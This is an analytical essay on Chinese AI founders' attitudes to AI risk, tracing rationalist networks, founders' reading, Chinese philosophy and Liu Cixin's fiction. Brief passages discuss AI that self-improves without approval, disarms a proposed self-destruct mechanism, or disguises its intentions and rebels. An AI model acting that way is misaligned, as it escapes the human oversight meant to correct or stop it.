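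The translators are trying to solve that problem, but their announcements on LessWrong show only that somebody wants to supply the texts. The ideas' spread depends on whether Chinese readers pass the texts on without encouragement from abroad. The Industrial Party may already meet the same need in China. *First, Dig the Latrines* compares it with LessWrong, whose followers also gathered around a huge work of fiction and want to rethink society through science.

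### Concordia AI and an engineer in Shenzhen

Concordia AI is the clearest case of the network itself reaching China. Brian Tse, who founded it in Beijing around 2020, had been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which was then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also written about China for 80,000 Hours with Todd and spoken at effective-altruist conferences. Historians of the network would place an American AI founder with these ties near its centre.

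Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, so it does not need the 50 members required of an association. It advises on AI safety and governance, reports on Chinese work in English and now also runs tests, such as its comparison of 47 models. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces an interview in which Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed how China and other countries could agree on standards for responsible AI. The introduction claims that AI safety in China is much more advanced than people generally appreciate. An organisation that works for international cooperation has a reason to favour that conclusion, but Concordia's growth gives it some support. Tse brought the concern about catastrophe to China and presented it as a matter of testing and policy, with little of the movement's moral philosophy.

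Wang (2025), in *Topology of "China AI"*, describes a different kind of contact. She interviewed an anonymous engineer, whom she calls H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He studied in California. He starts his day on X, debates on LessWrong and treats *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and formal systems, as scripture. When ChatGPT appeared, he deleted Zhihu, which he thought was full of second-hand opinions, and spent many hours on LessWrong instead.

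H went to the rationalists' forum for technical discussion. He remembers arguments about what the transformer, the design behind modern language models, really represents, and he says that people in his field were excited then and had not yet developed "AI doom anxiety". He complains that China's AI scene suffers from "metaphysical poverty" because everyone is too busy building to ask what the technology is, but he also thinks Silicon Valley has too many philosopher kings. As far as the interview shows, he read the forum for years without becoming a rationalist. Wang assumes that China has countless engineers like him. If so, a count of followers would miss many people there who know the ideas well.

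### Have the heads of Chinese companies met these ideas?

Legg, Musk and Amodei all had documented ties to the American networks before they started their companies. No such tie is publicly known for Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Tang Jie of Z.ai or Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because Chinese founders give few interviews and no court has published their correspondence, whereas journalists have spent years looking into the Americans' friendships and a lawsuit made their emails public.

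Z.ai has had the closest contact. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, attended an AI safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024 with Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The resulting statement said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. jacquesthibs reports that two and a half years later, the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That need not break the rule, since people could approve each step, but the company evidently did not give up on self-improvement after the meeting. Zhang's attendance is also a much weaker tie than Legg's or Amodei's, and it came five years after the company was founded.

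Liang seems to have come to believe in AGI in a different way. H could think of perhaps no other Chinese founder truly committed to it, and he attributed Liang's conviction to a technical idea. H said Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse", meaning that it should use only a small part of its network at a time, as the brain does. A person can come to believe in AGI through this idea without considering any argument about its dangers.

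Chinese executives who do not share the American alarm may never have encountered the argument for it, may have encountered it and been indifferent, or may have rejected it. Only the first possibility would support the simple lineage explanation, and by late 2026 it had become hard to believe of anyone running a large AI company. Xu Zhijun of Huawei had clearly encountered some version of the argument, because he gave a reason why the Chinese market did not feel the danger yet. Lao Mein's colleagues were indifferent, since they did not dispute the problem but were waiting for somebody to pay them to work on it.

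Some people reject these ideas only in part. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, published a blog post in September 2026 that Zhang translated. He expected AI to match or surpass him at his job within a year. He feared that a few companies would keep the most advanced AI for themselves, and he said he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He wanted to give everyone the best AI openly and cheaply, because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. Yudkowsky would think this made the danger worse. Liu shares some of the Americans' dread and their feeling of being trapped in a race, but he wants protection from the companies that warn about AI as much as from AI itself.

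A defender of the lineage explanation can still argue that timing matters. Altman praised Bostrom's book ten months before OpenAI existed, when the argument about AI risk came from a philosopher with no commercial interest in persuading him. A Chinese founder who first paid attention to it in September 2026 heard much the same argument from the head of a rival company, along with a request to slow down.

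## What do Chinese technology founders read instead?

In August 2024 Tanner Greer, an American essayist with many readers in Silicon Valley, asked on Twitter which books belonged to what the writer Jasmine Sun had called the "vague tech canon". Patrick Collison, co-founder of Stripe, replied with a list, and Greer published it with other people's additions in *The Silicon Valley Canon* on Scholar's Stage. Three of its 46 entries came from circles that worried about AI: LessWrong, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the blog of the rationalist Scott Alexander. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, added Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Most of the rest are science fiction, biographies, histories of computing and advice on running a company.

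The list is Collison's well-informed impression rather than a count of readers. He said it covered the ideas he thought influential, not the books people ought to read, and in *Silicon Valley Canon & History* he calls it "a first cut". Greg Brockman ran his LessWrong reading group at Collison's company, so Collison was well placed to notice that forum and perhaps to overrate it. Greer doubts that the average founder has read everything on the list and suspects that some people get by on reviews and podcasts. Most of the list has little to do with AI. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*, the political scientist Henry Farrell finds in it a long-standing dream of remaking politics in Silicon Valley's image.

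Afra Wang's *The China Tech Canon* (2025) tries to describe the Chinese counterpart. She drew on founders' public remarks, the forewords they wrote for translated books and, for the AI founders, Chinese podcasts. Unlike Greer and Collison, she names readers for most of the modern books she includes. But she chose the examples herself, and she doubts that a single Chinese canon exists, because a founder who grew up under Mao has little in common with one who came home from Stanford to start an AI company. Most of the readers she names sell phones or cars, deliver food or run a messaging app. Only Yang Zhilin of Moonshot leads one of the young companies at the centre of the argument about AGI.

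### Books from California

Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, was a computer science student in Wuhan in 1987 when he read *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the hobbyists who built the first personal computers. He has said the book kept him awake for days, dreaming of a world-class company. Later he read the American management books that Chinese publishers were translating, including Jim Collins's *Built to Last* and Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup*. Wang thinks Xiaomi's quick prototypes and obsession with users came from these books.

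Wang Xing, who founded the delivery company Meituan, prefers Peter Thiel. He regularly recommends Thiel's *Zero to One* (2014) and likes to ask people its best-known question, "What important truth do very few people agree with you on?" Thiel advises founders to escape competition and build a monopoly, which lets them plan for the long term. Robin Li of Baidu said that reading Ben Horowitz's memoir of running a start-up felt like reliving his own experiences. The founders of three leading electric-car companies all cite Ashlee Vance's biography of Elon Musk as an important influence.

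Kevin Kelly, a founder of the American magazine *Wired*, has a far bigger following in China than in the United States. Zhang Xiaolong, who created WeChat at Tencent, said that any product manager who had not read Kelly's *Out of Control* had incomplete knowledge, and his team carried the book around and revered it.

Some of this is for show. The Chinese edition of James Gleick's *The Information* has forewords by Lei Jun, Zhang Xiaolong and others, and Wang thinks founders compete to write them to show that they belong in the same conversation as Jobs and Musk. A foreword is therefore better evidence of what a founder wants to be seen to have read than of what influenced him.

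### Mao, the classics and the Party

Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei after serving in the army, often uses Maoist vocabulary. Wang found that many companies with large sales forces treat *The Selected Works of Mao Zedong* as a manual for recruiting, training and motivating thousands of people in a hostile market. Companies adapted Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside into winning small towns before big ones, which is how the shopping company PDD rose. Wang Xing said that, politics aside, he increasingly admired the Communists for surviving and growing stronger in harsh conditions before 1949. Ren saw no conflict between Mao and American management, and Huawei copied almost all of IBM's product development system.

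Wang's "grey canon" consists of the Confucian *Analects*, the Daoist *Dao De Jing* and the writings of Han Feizi, a Legalist who advised rulers to govern by strict reward and punishment. Founders rarely put these on a booklist, so she infers their influence from how companies behave, for example from the ruthless incentive schemes of delivery firms. This is the weakest part of her account, because American warehouses also time their workers to the second without Han Feizi's influence.

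Founders also study Party and government documents closely. Some read *People's Daily* commentaries line by line, and phrases such as "new quality productive forces" quickly become company slogans. This habit could influence their beliefs about AI more than any translated book. When the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival, founders had a professional reason to read it carefully, whereas they would read Bostrom only out of curiosity.

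### Did the literature of AI danger stay behind?

The two essays suggest that Chinese founders adopted much of Silicon Valley's reading but not its books about dangerous AI. Wang mentions readers of five of Collison's titles: *The Lean Startup*, *Zero to One*, Horowitz's memoir, the Musk biography and David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. Wang mentions no readers of Collison's three entries from circles worried about AI.

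That absence is weak evidence. Someone who drew five titles at random from Collison's 46 would miss all three entries on the dangers of AI about 70% of the time, since all three would have to be among the 41 titles left over (41/46 × 40/45 × 39/44). Founders do not choose books at random, but a sample this small would probably have missed Bostrom even if they read him as often as the others.

Publishers certainly did not leave him out. CITIC Press, a large state-owned house, published the Chinese editions of both *Zero to One* and *Superintelligence*.

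The business books also contain some of the argument about AI risk. Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, ends *Zero to One* with four futures for humanity that he takes from Bostrom, one of which is extinction. But he also says that replacement by computers is a worry for the 22nd century. Vance's biography of Musk opens with a dinner at which Musk says he is afraid that Larry Page will build AI that destroys mankind. The electric-car founders, who say the book influenced them, read about that fear in its first pages, but the book apparently made them want to build cars.

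Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) comes closest to the subject of AI risk, and its lesson is almost the opposite of Bostrom's. Kelly argues that really powerful machines will have to grow and adapt like living things, and that their makers must accept losing control of them to make this possible. The Chinese title is 失控, the same word that Chinese officials now use for the risk of losing control of AI. WeChat's product managers had therefore encountered a favorable view of uncontrollable machines years before ChatGPT.

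The heads of the AI companies have disclosed little about their reading. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek wrote a preface to the Chinese edition of a biography of Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune by trading on computer models, as Liang did before he turned to AI. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai said he was influenced by a colleague's remark in a café that if they were as addicted to research as Tang was to coffee, their research would be excellent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his account. Neither man is known to have published a reading list, so nobody can conclude that they haven't read Bostrom.

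### Yang Zhilin and David Deutsch

Yang is the exception. Wang reports that Yang says *The Beginning of Infinity* shaped his thinking about language models. According to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), he nearly chose the humanities at school, and he took up programming at university after reading about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel. He studied in Tang Jie's laboratory, then spent four years on a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He published papers with both Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later reached opposite conclusions about the danger of AI.

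Deutsch is a British physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing. In his account, knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them. Every solution brings new problems, but people with the right knowledge can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow. He blames all evils on a lack of knowledge, so he thinks it is dangerous to hold back discoveries just because nobody has shown they are safe.

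His view of AI follows from this. Any mind that can create explanations, as human minds can, can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. A machine with this ability might be faster or have more memory, but it would not be a higher kind of mind, and people could use the same technology to keep up. Deutsch thinks such a machine would be a person and have a person's rights. He also rejects the kind of forecasts that American executives like to give. In a passage quoted in OSV's *The Infinite Loops Canon*, he writes that no good explanation can predict the outcome, or even the probability, of events that new knowledge will significantly affect. If he is right, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is meaningless.

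These arguments are reassuring, but less so than they first appear. A machine that thought a million times faster than its makers could be very hard to control even if it had the same kind of mind. Nobody can promise safety without being able to put a probability on catastrophe. Dwarkesh Patel, who disagrees with Deutsch about AI, asked him in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* whether AIs will be smarter than people and how powerful more limited AIs could become. A system could break into a company's network without being able to create explanations in Deutsch's sense.

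Yang sometimes sounds like Deutsch. A Thai profile in Spring News (2026) connects the book with his belief that each solved problem leads to a new one, and in it he compares building AI to walking towards an endless, unknown snow mountain. At the January conference he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot. He said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people must not let fear halt progress. He had evidently come across the arguments for fearing AGI. He said the danger was no reason to stop, but did not claim it was small.

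But Yang ignores Deutsch on the point that matters most to his work. Deutsch has long argued that better chatbots will not lead to AGI, because nobody yet understands how creativity works and a breakthrough in philosophy must come first. According to Spring News, Yang's rule is not to look for a new algorithm while more scale will solve the problem. He may have liked the book because he was already an optimist. Sam Altman has also recommended it, yet he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

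Yang's employees seem to share his mood. Liu Mo (2026), an independent writer, spent 100 hours inside Moonshot for the Chinese magazine *Renwu* and interviewed about thirty of them. They talked about rock music, taste and genius, and one hoped that AGI would amount to "N Einsteins" working on humanity's hardest problems. The article quotes none of them on the dangers of AGI, but it is about how the company organises itself, so Liu may not have asked about them.

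### Does Chinese philosophy make people calmer?

In a broader version of the cultural argument, the books a founder has read hardly matter, because anyone who grows up in China absorbs Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas that make intelligent machines less frightening. The clearest statement of this argument is *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* by Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Song wants to explain why there has been less panic about existential risk in China than in the West.

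Her main reason is that none of the three traditions puts human beings at the top of the universe, so a cleverer machine is less of a threat to how their followers see humanity's place. The *I Ching*, the ancient book of changes behind both Confucian and Daoist thought, places humans between heaven and earth as one part of nature. Buddhists regard people as one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital super-being would be one more.

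Song adds that the *I Ching* treats constant change as normal, which makes an uncertain future less frightening. She also notes that all three traditions ask people to improve themselves before trying to improve the world. On this view, people may be the problem, because greedy and competitive people cannot build a moral machine.

She concedes several points to the other side. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Respect for nature could justify suppressing AI, since AI is not natural. She finds human-centred thinking still prevalent in industrialising China. Many of the philosophers she describes also do not believe that machines will surpass people, which would keep people from any tradition calm.

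The reasoning also has a gap, because a person can accept that humanity is not supreme and still object to its extinction. A Buddhist who cares about all sentient beings has even more reason than Bostrom to dread the paperclip maximiser, which would destroy animals too. Moreover, Song is describing philosophers, and nobody has shown that Liang or Yang reasons this way. The closest thing to evidence in Liu's account of Moonshot is software that engineers named Kosong, Malay for "empty", after the Buddhist phrase "emptiness is form".

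In *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, Dreyer (2026) takes the cultural argument further. He describes Chinese writing as a vast map of interlocking patterns and says that a civilisation that thinks this way, and sees the individual as part of a larger network, finds its "ultimate realization" in the neural network. This claim is hard to falsify. Big Think points out that claims of a natural affinity between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

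People have also drawn the opposite conclusion from the same classics, that Daoist and Confucian distrust of man-made things held back Chinese technology. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* summarises a talk by a Professor Zhang, who disputed this common belief, arguing that inventions kept appearing under the Han, Tang, Northern Song and Yuan dynasties whatever the philosophers thought of them. If the philosophers' disapproval did so little to stop inventors, reading their work may not make executives much calmer about AGI.

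Other countries offer one test of Song's claim. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans, who share much of the Confucian and Buddhist inheritance. That fits her argument, but the figure was only about a fifth in India and Israel, where few people have read Confucius. The survey is also a limited test because it asked about AI in general, and someone can be excited about chatbots while fearing superintelligence.

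### The apocalypse as a Western inheritance

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, traces the dramatic story in Western writing about intelligent machines to Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world, expected God to replace it soon, and hoped the saved would have perfected bodies in the new one. Geraci finds the same pattern in Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They regard the body as weak and mortal, expect machine intelligence to transform the world soon, and hope people will escape death by moving their minds into machines.

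If Geraci is right, Chinese executives may be calm because they did not grow up with the religious story of apocalypse. Amodei's complaint about quasi-religious talk of AI risk suggests that Geraci is describing something real. But Geraci's main examples are optimists, so his thesis explains Kurzweil better than it explains Yudkowsky. The resemblance between religious stories and predictions about AI also does not prove that one came from the other. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on theology, and a reader in Beijing can follow every step of it.

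China also has apocalyptic traditions. The Yellow Turban rebels of the year 184 expected heaven to bring in an age of Great Peace, and later Buddhist sects waited for the future Buddha, Maitreya, to end a corrupt era. Some Chinese entrepreneurs use such language about AI today. *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports the views of the founder of Shanda, once China's leading online games company. Chen wants people to embed human will and memory in machine intelligence, so that when a new "God" awakens, it carries humanity within it instead of erasing it. Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andreessen all come from countries full of Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world, yet they are calm about AI.

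### Zhao Tingyang

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that Chinese philosophy leads to calm. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, introduced him to English readers in 2018 with a translation of a long essay on AI. Jeffrey Ding was then a graduate student at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford. Zhao worries about self-driving cars, unemployment, weapons and the way technology separates people from each other, but he treats superintelligence as an existential risk and sets three conditions for surviving it:

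- People need almost limitless energy, so that they and the machines do not have to compete for it.
- Engineers should build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to modify its own programming.
- The world needs a new politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven").

*Tianxia* is an ancient Chinese idea of a single political order that includes the whole world. Zhao had spent years developing it as an alternative to rivalry between nations. He draws his remedy from the classical tradition, but that tradition did not keep him from being afraid. His bomb might fail because a system clever enough to be dangerous might find and disarm it first. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, which suggests that it would try.

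Zhao remains pessimistic about AI. In 2022 he published a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*). In June 2026 he endorsed *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses* by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. In the endorsement, he warned that every proposed response to superintelligence might fail and hoped that time would "be willing to wait for humanity" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026).

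Yang Qingfeng combines the two traditions. Like Bostrom, he sees the danger as a machine that pursues human goals without limit, rather than a malicious one. He also draws on the Confucian ideal of the sage and the unity of humanity and nature, and he proposes a mutually beneficial compact between people and superintelligence. *Superintelligence development* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, applies something like Song's self-cultivation to the machine. It argues that external rules would probably not control a superintelligence, which would ideally develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. It also urges countries not to turn AI into an arms race.

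There is no more evidence that AI executives read the professors Zhao and Yang Qingfeng than that they read Song's calmer philosophers. No head of a Chinese AI company is known to have taken up Zhao's proposals. Z.ai plans to build a "fully self-training" model, which would probably set off the bomb Zhao proposes.

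## Does science fiction explain the difference?

Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, traces the outlook of Western AI builders to the novels they read when they were young. In Thompson's interviews, he called this "sort of a hot take". He said these builders grew up on stories about a utopia that comes after AGI and believe they are now building it. His example was *The Player of Games* (1988) by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks.

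Schneider's remark can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that fiction gives people beliefs about what intelligent machines will do, so executives' fears should roughly match the machines in their favourite books. The weak claim is that fiction supplies only images and words, which people use to express beliefs they got elsewhere. In that case, two people could love the same novel and disagree completely about AI.

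### Kind machines and their American readers

*The Player of Games* belongs to a series about the Culture, a galaxy-wide civilisation in which everyone has plenty and, according to HILOBROW's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)* (2024), "humans and sentient machines cooperate". The most powerful machines, the Minds, run the ships and habitats where people live. In the novel, the Culture sends Gurgeh, a famous game player, to a cruel empire that chooses its emperor through a very complicated board game. Gurgeh beats the emperor, and the reader learns that machines had been steering him all along to bring the empire down.

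Dario Amodei retells this plot near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. A player's moves in the game reflect his politics, so Amodei takes Gurgeh's victory to mean that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". Demis Hassabis has called the series the best picture of a future after AGI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also cites it. Nautilus reports that Elon Musk named three of his floating rocket-landing platforms after Banks's starships. Two of the names, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, come from *The Player of Games*.

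Musk also says Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars try to shorten a dark age, taught him to prolong civilisation. His company's chatbot, Grok, is named after a Martian word in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Musk recommends another Heinlein novel, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a computer becomes conscious and helps the Moon's colonists win independence.

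Most of the machines in these books are friendly, so the books could more easily have encouraged the ambition to build AI than the fear of it. A reader who hopes to live in the Culture has to think that AGI is possible and that superintelligence will follow, but not that it will turn on its makers. Banks's people live very well even though they have lost control of their machines, since nobody could overrule the Minds if the Minds all agreed. Banks spends little time on how anyone made the Minds kind, which is the problem that worries Bostrom most.

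Musk liked Banks's fictional machines while fearing real ones. He announced the names of his first two landing platforms in January 2015, the same month as his gift for AI safety research. He and Bezos have also borrowed selectively from the novels. The Culture has no money or private companies, and neither man has proposed abolishing them.

Amodei's use of fiction fits the weak claim better. In the same 2024 essay, he warned against discussing AI in an excessively "sci-fi" tone before using Banks as an illustration. He took the title of *The Adolescence of Technology* from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He uses the scene to introduce the dangers of AI, but bases his argument for taking them seriously on the behaviour of AI models and on politics.

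### The Three-Body Problem

Wang compares Liu Cixin's trilogy to *Foundation* and says the trilogy has given China's technology elite a way to think about technology, geopolitics and the fate of civilisations. Liu was an engineer at a power station when a magazine began serialising the first volume, *The Three-Body Problem*, in 2006. *The Dark Forest* followed in 2008 and *Death's End* in 2010.

The story begins during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that Mao started in 1966. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, at a secret military radio station, she receives a message from Trisolaris, a planet with three suns that alternately burns and freezes. The sender, a pacifist, begs her not to answer, because an answer would show his people where Earth is. She has lost hope in humanity, so she replies and invites them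 to come.

Their fleet needs about four centuries to arrive, and they worry that human science will overtake theirs in the meantime. So they send sophons, computers each made by unfolding a proton into two dimensions, etching circuits on it and folding it up again. The sophons spy on everyone and spoil particle physics experiments, which halts basic science. In the second volume, humanity builds some two thousand warships and feels safe until a single droplet-shaped alien probe destroys nearly all of them. The sociologist Luo Ji then saves Earth with a threat that depends on the dark forest argument.

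Artificial intelligence plays a small part in all this. The sophons are intelligent machines of a sort, but they obey their makers, and the danger to people comes from the makers.

### The dark forest argument

ChinaFile's *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars* summarises Liu's image of the universe as a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter, moving under cover and ready to eliminate anyone who is exposed. Luo Ji works out why this should be so:

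1. The first need of every civilisation is to survive.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed, so in the end they compete for it.
3. No civilisation can verify another's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, neither can be sure that the other believes it, and a question takes years to travel between stars. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. Technology can leap ahead suddenly, in what Liu calls a technological explosion. A primitive neighbour may be a deadly one by the time anybody checks again.
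5. The safest policy is therefore to hide, and to destroy any civilisation that gives away its position.

Luo Ji's threat is to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, so that some unknown hunter will destroy it.

Whether a civilisation should hide or strike depends on the risks. Suppose it values its survival at 1,000,000 units, sees a 1% chance that a neighbour will one day destroy it, and would lose 100 units by wiping the neighbour out. Leaving the neighbour alone has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, a hundred times the loss from striking. Now suppose the strike has a 5% chance of revealing the attacker to a third civilisation, which would destroy the attacker. The expected loss from striking rises to 100 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,100 units, so hiding is better. In both cases, the 99% chance that the neighbour is harmless does little to protect it.

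Each of Liu's premises has a close counterpart in the case for fearing AI. The first two match Bostrom's point about self-preservation and resources. The third matches the problem that nobody can yet reliably verify what an AI system intends. The fourth, the technological explosion, matches Good's intelligence explosion, which takes place in a single machine. A founder who believed in the dark forest and applied it to AI would refuse to build a superintelligence, or would destroy it at the first sign of a leap in its abilities. If the strong claim about fiction were true, Liu's readers should be among the most frightened people in the industry.

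They could fairly object that the comparison is loose. Engineers can question an AI system, test it thousands of times and switch it off while it is still weak, whereas Liu's hunters know only where another hunter is. Engineers also cannot hide from a system running in their own data centre, as the hunters hide from each other. Liu told China Daily in 2017 that his argument applies between stars and not between groups of people, who belong to one species and can talk about what they do not understand. He said that missing this was his readers' biggest misunderstanding. An AI system is not human, but it learns from human writing and can at least hold a conversation.

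In an article that 凤凰网 carried in December 2026, the Chinese venture capital firm 纪源资本 suggested that AI systems with different goals might come to distrust each other as Liu's civilisations do. It added that if people and AI were forced into opposition, they might fight for control by the law of the dark forest.

### From the end of the Solar System to a sales pitch

Chinese business people mostly apply Liu's ideas to each other. Wang says people in boardrooms and policy circles now commonly use the "dark forest law", the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion" as shorthand when they discuss competitors, uncertainty and the fragility of trust. They also like the "wallfacer", a strategist who keeps his plan in his head because the sophons can spy on everything else. Writers have published many essays on the internet strategies of the Three-Body universe and on "Three-Body management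 science".

The phrase that has spread furthest is 降维打击 (*jiangwei daji*), or "dimensional reduction strike". In *Death's End*, an unknown civilisation attacks the Solar System with an object that looks like a small slip of paper. The three-dimensional space around it collapses into two dimensions, and the planets and everyone on them become a flat picture. Human weapons are useless because the attackers have changed the space in which people live. Later, a character explains that the universe once had ten dimensions and that civilisations have been destroying them one by one in wars of this kind. To survive, attackers have to adapt themselves to life in fewer dimensions.

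In business, the phrase describes a company with far better technology or resources entering a simpler market, where the existing firms cannot compete with it. A typical case would be a phone maker with thousands of software engineers starting to sell rice cookers.

Liang Wenfeng used the phrase 降维打击 ("dimensional reduction strike") at DeepSeek's meeting with investors in May 2026, when he explained why the company should not put much effort into products yet. He said that a company at a high technical level carries out a 降维打击 when it does work one level down, and that products were a by-product on the road to AGI. The Chinese outlet elsewhere别处发生 collected 52 of his remarks from several sources and warned that some of the wording might differ slightly from the original.

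Liang's remark puts DeepSeek in the position of the aliens. Like most business people who use the phrase, he kept the novel's idea of overwhelming superiority and left out the extinction. He also left out the part that best fits an AI race, in which everyone who uses the weapon helps to ruin the universe they all live in. He could have made the same point without science fiction. The remark is therefore good evidence that he expects AGI research to give DeepSeek an advantage over its rivals, but hardly any evidence of what he thinks AGI would do to humanity. It also doesn't show that he has read the trilogy, because the phrase is now part of everyday Chinese.

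Chinese companies borrowed from fiction in this way before Liu. At Alibaba, according to Wang, employees took nicknames from the martial arts novels of Jin Yong, and meeting rooms had names such as "Peach Blossom Island". Such names are not evidence that the employees believed what the novels describe.

Liu's vocabulary weakens one explanation for Chinese silence about AI risk, which is that an engineer who has never heard of "p(doom)" might lack the words for his unease. A Chinese founder could describe a machine that suddenly leaps ahead, with intentions that nobody can verify, in two of Liu's phrases that every colleague would recognise.

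### Liu Cixin on AI

Liu does not draw a frightening conclusion about AI from his books. In an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic, excerpted in NewPages' *At Chinese Literature Today*, he listed AI smarter than people among the crises humanity should anticipate. In 2023 he used ChatGPT to help write a speech. He said the program would affect society but would not lead to AI ruling people, "like what happens in science fiction", Tracy Quin of the *South China Morning Post* reported. A year later he told *Global Times* that AI might approach or even surpass human intelligence in the long term.

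Liu gave his fullest statement in People's Daily Online's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (October 2026), where he said he had "a strong affection for AI". He argued that people evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread beyond Earth with their present abilities, but that AI could do it for them. "That future may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful," he said. Asked about the singularity, he replied that humanity still had many options and that people would more likely merge with AI as brain-computer interfaces improved.

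Liu therefore accepts that machines may surpass people and even inherit the future, but this troubles him much less than it troubles Bostrom. His position resembles Kurzweil's or Larry Page's. Caution about predicting doom in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, probably doesn't fully explain his tone, since he volunteered that the future may not belong to humans.

Liu says he loves AI, but he has worries about it. In a more recent interview described by 凤凰网, he said that today's AI comes from one line of research, which trains systems on huge amounts of data. He had expected other approaches to succeed first, such as systems that reason from explicit rules or evolve through competition and selection. He said that if one of these had a breakthrough and someone combined it with existing models, intelligence might jump further than anyone expects. People might also be unable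 to judge a mind so far above their own, just as an ant on a table cannot judge a human's. He thinks AI that helps create its successors deserves attention because it could improve very fast, which is close to Good's argument.

Liu has also grown uneasy about the trilogy's influence. He told People's Daily Online that he might hesitate to include some of its darker themes today. He meant them as storytelling devices, but readers have taken them as a theory of the universe, and he sometimes feels he has lit a fire that "burns beyond my control". *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future*, China Film Insider's account of his visit to Germany, reports that he considers it a misunderstanding to read science fiction as prediction.

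### Other Chinese stories about thinking machines

China's oldest robot story is about a machine that misbehaves. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman presents King Mu of Zhou with an artificial man who sings and dances. When the figure winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and wants to execute the craftsman. The craftsman saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue.

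*Imagining AI*, a 2023 collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, examines such stories across many cultures. Four chapters deal with China. Bing Song's is about philosophy, and Zhang Baichun and Tian Miao's is about ancient thinkers' views of machinery. The other two are about science fiction. Wu Yan's runs from antiquity to the era of Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms from 1978, and Zhang Feng's covers recent work.

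Wu and Zhang, who uses the pen name Sanfeng, had presented similar material at a Beijing seminar in 2020. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises their talks. In Wu's account, stories written before the reforms mostly showed computers and robots as educational and obedient servants. Between 1978 and 1983, writers began to ask what moral rules such machines should follow. One of them, Wei Yahua, is best known for a story in which a man marries a robot and is ruined by its perfect obedience. Later writers took up machines that disguise their intentions and rebel, behaviour that safety researchers now test for.

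Zhang, by contrast, wanted writers to concentrate on the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI causes in ordinary life, and many do. According to the Berggruen Institute's summary, it is hard to exaggerate the influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology gone wrong, on these writers. A reader of their stories would learn to worry about AI, but more about its effects on families than about extinction.

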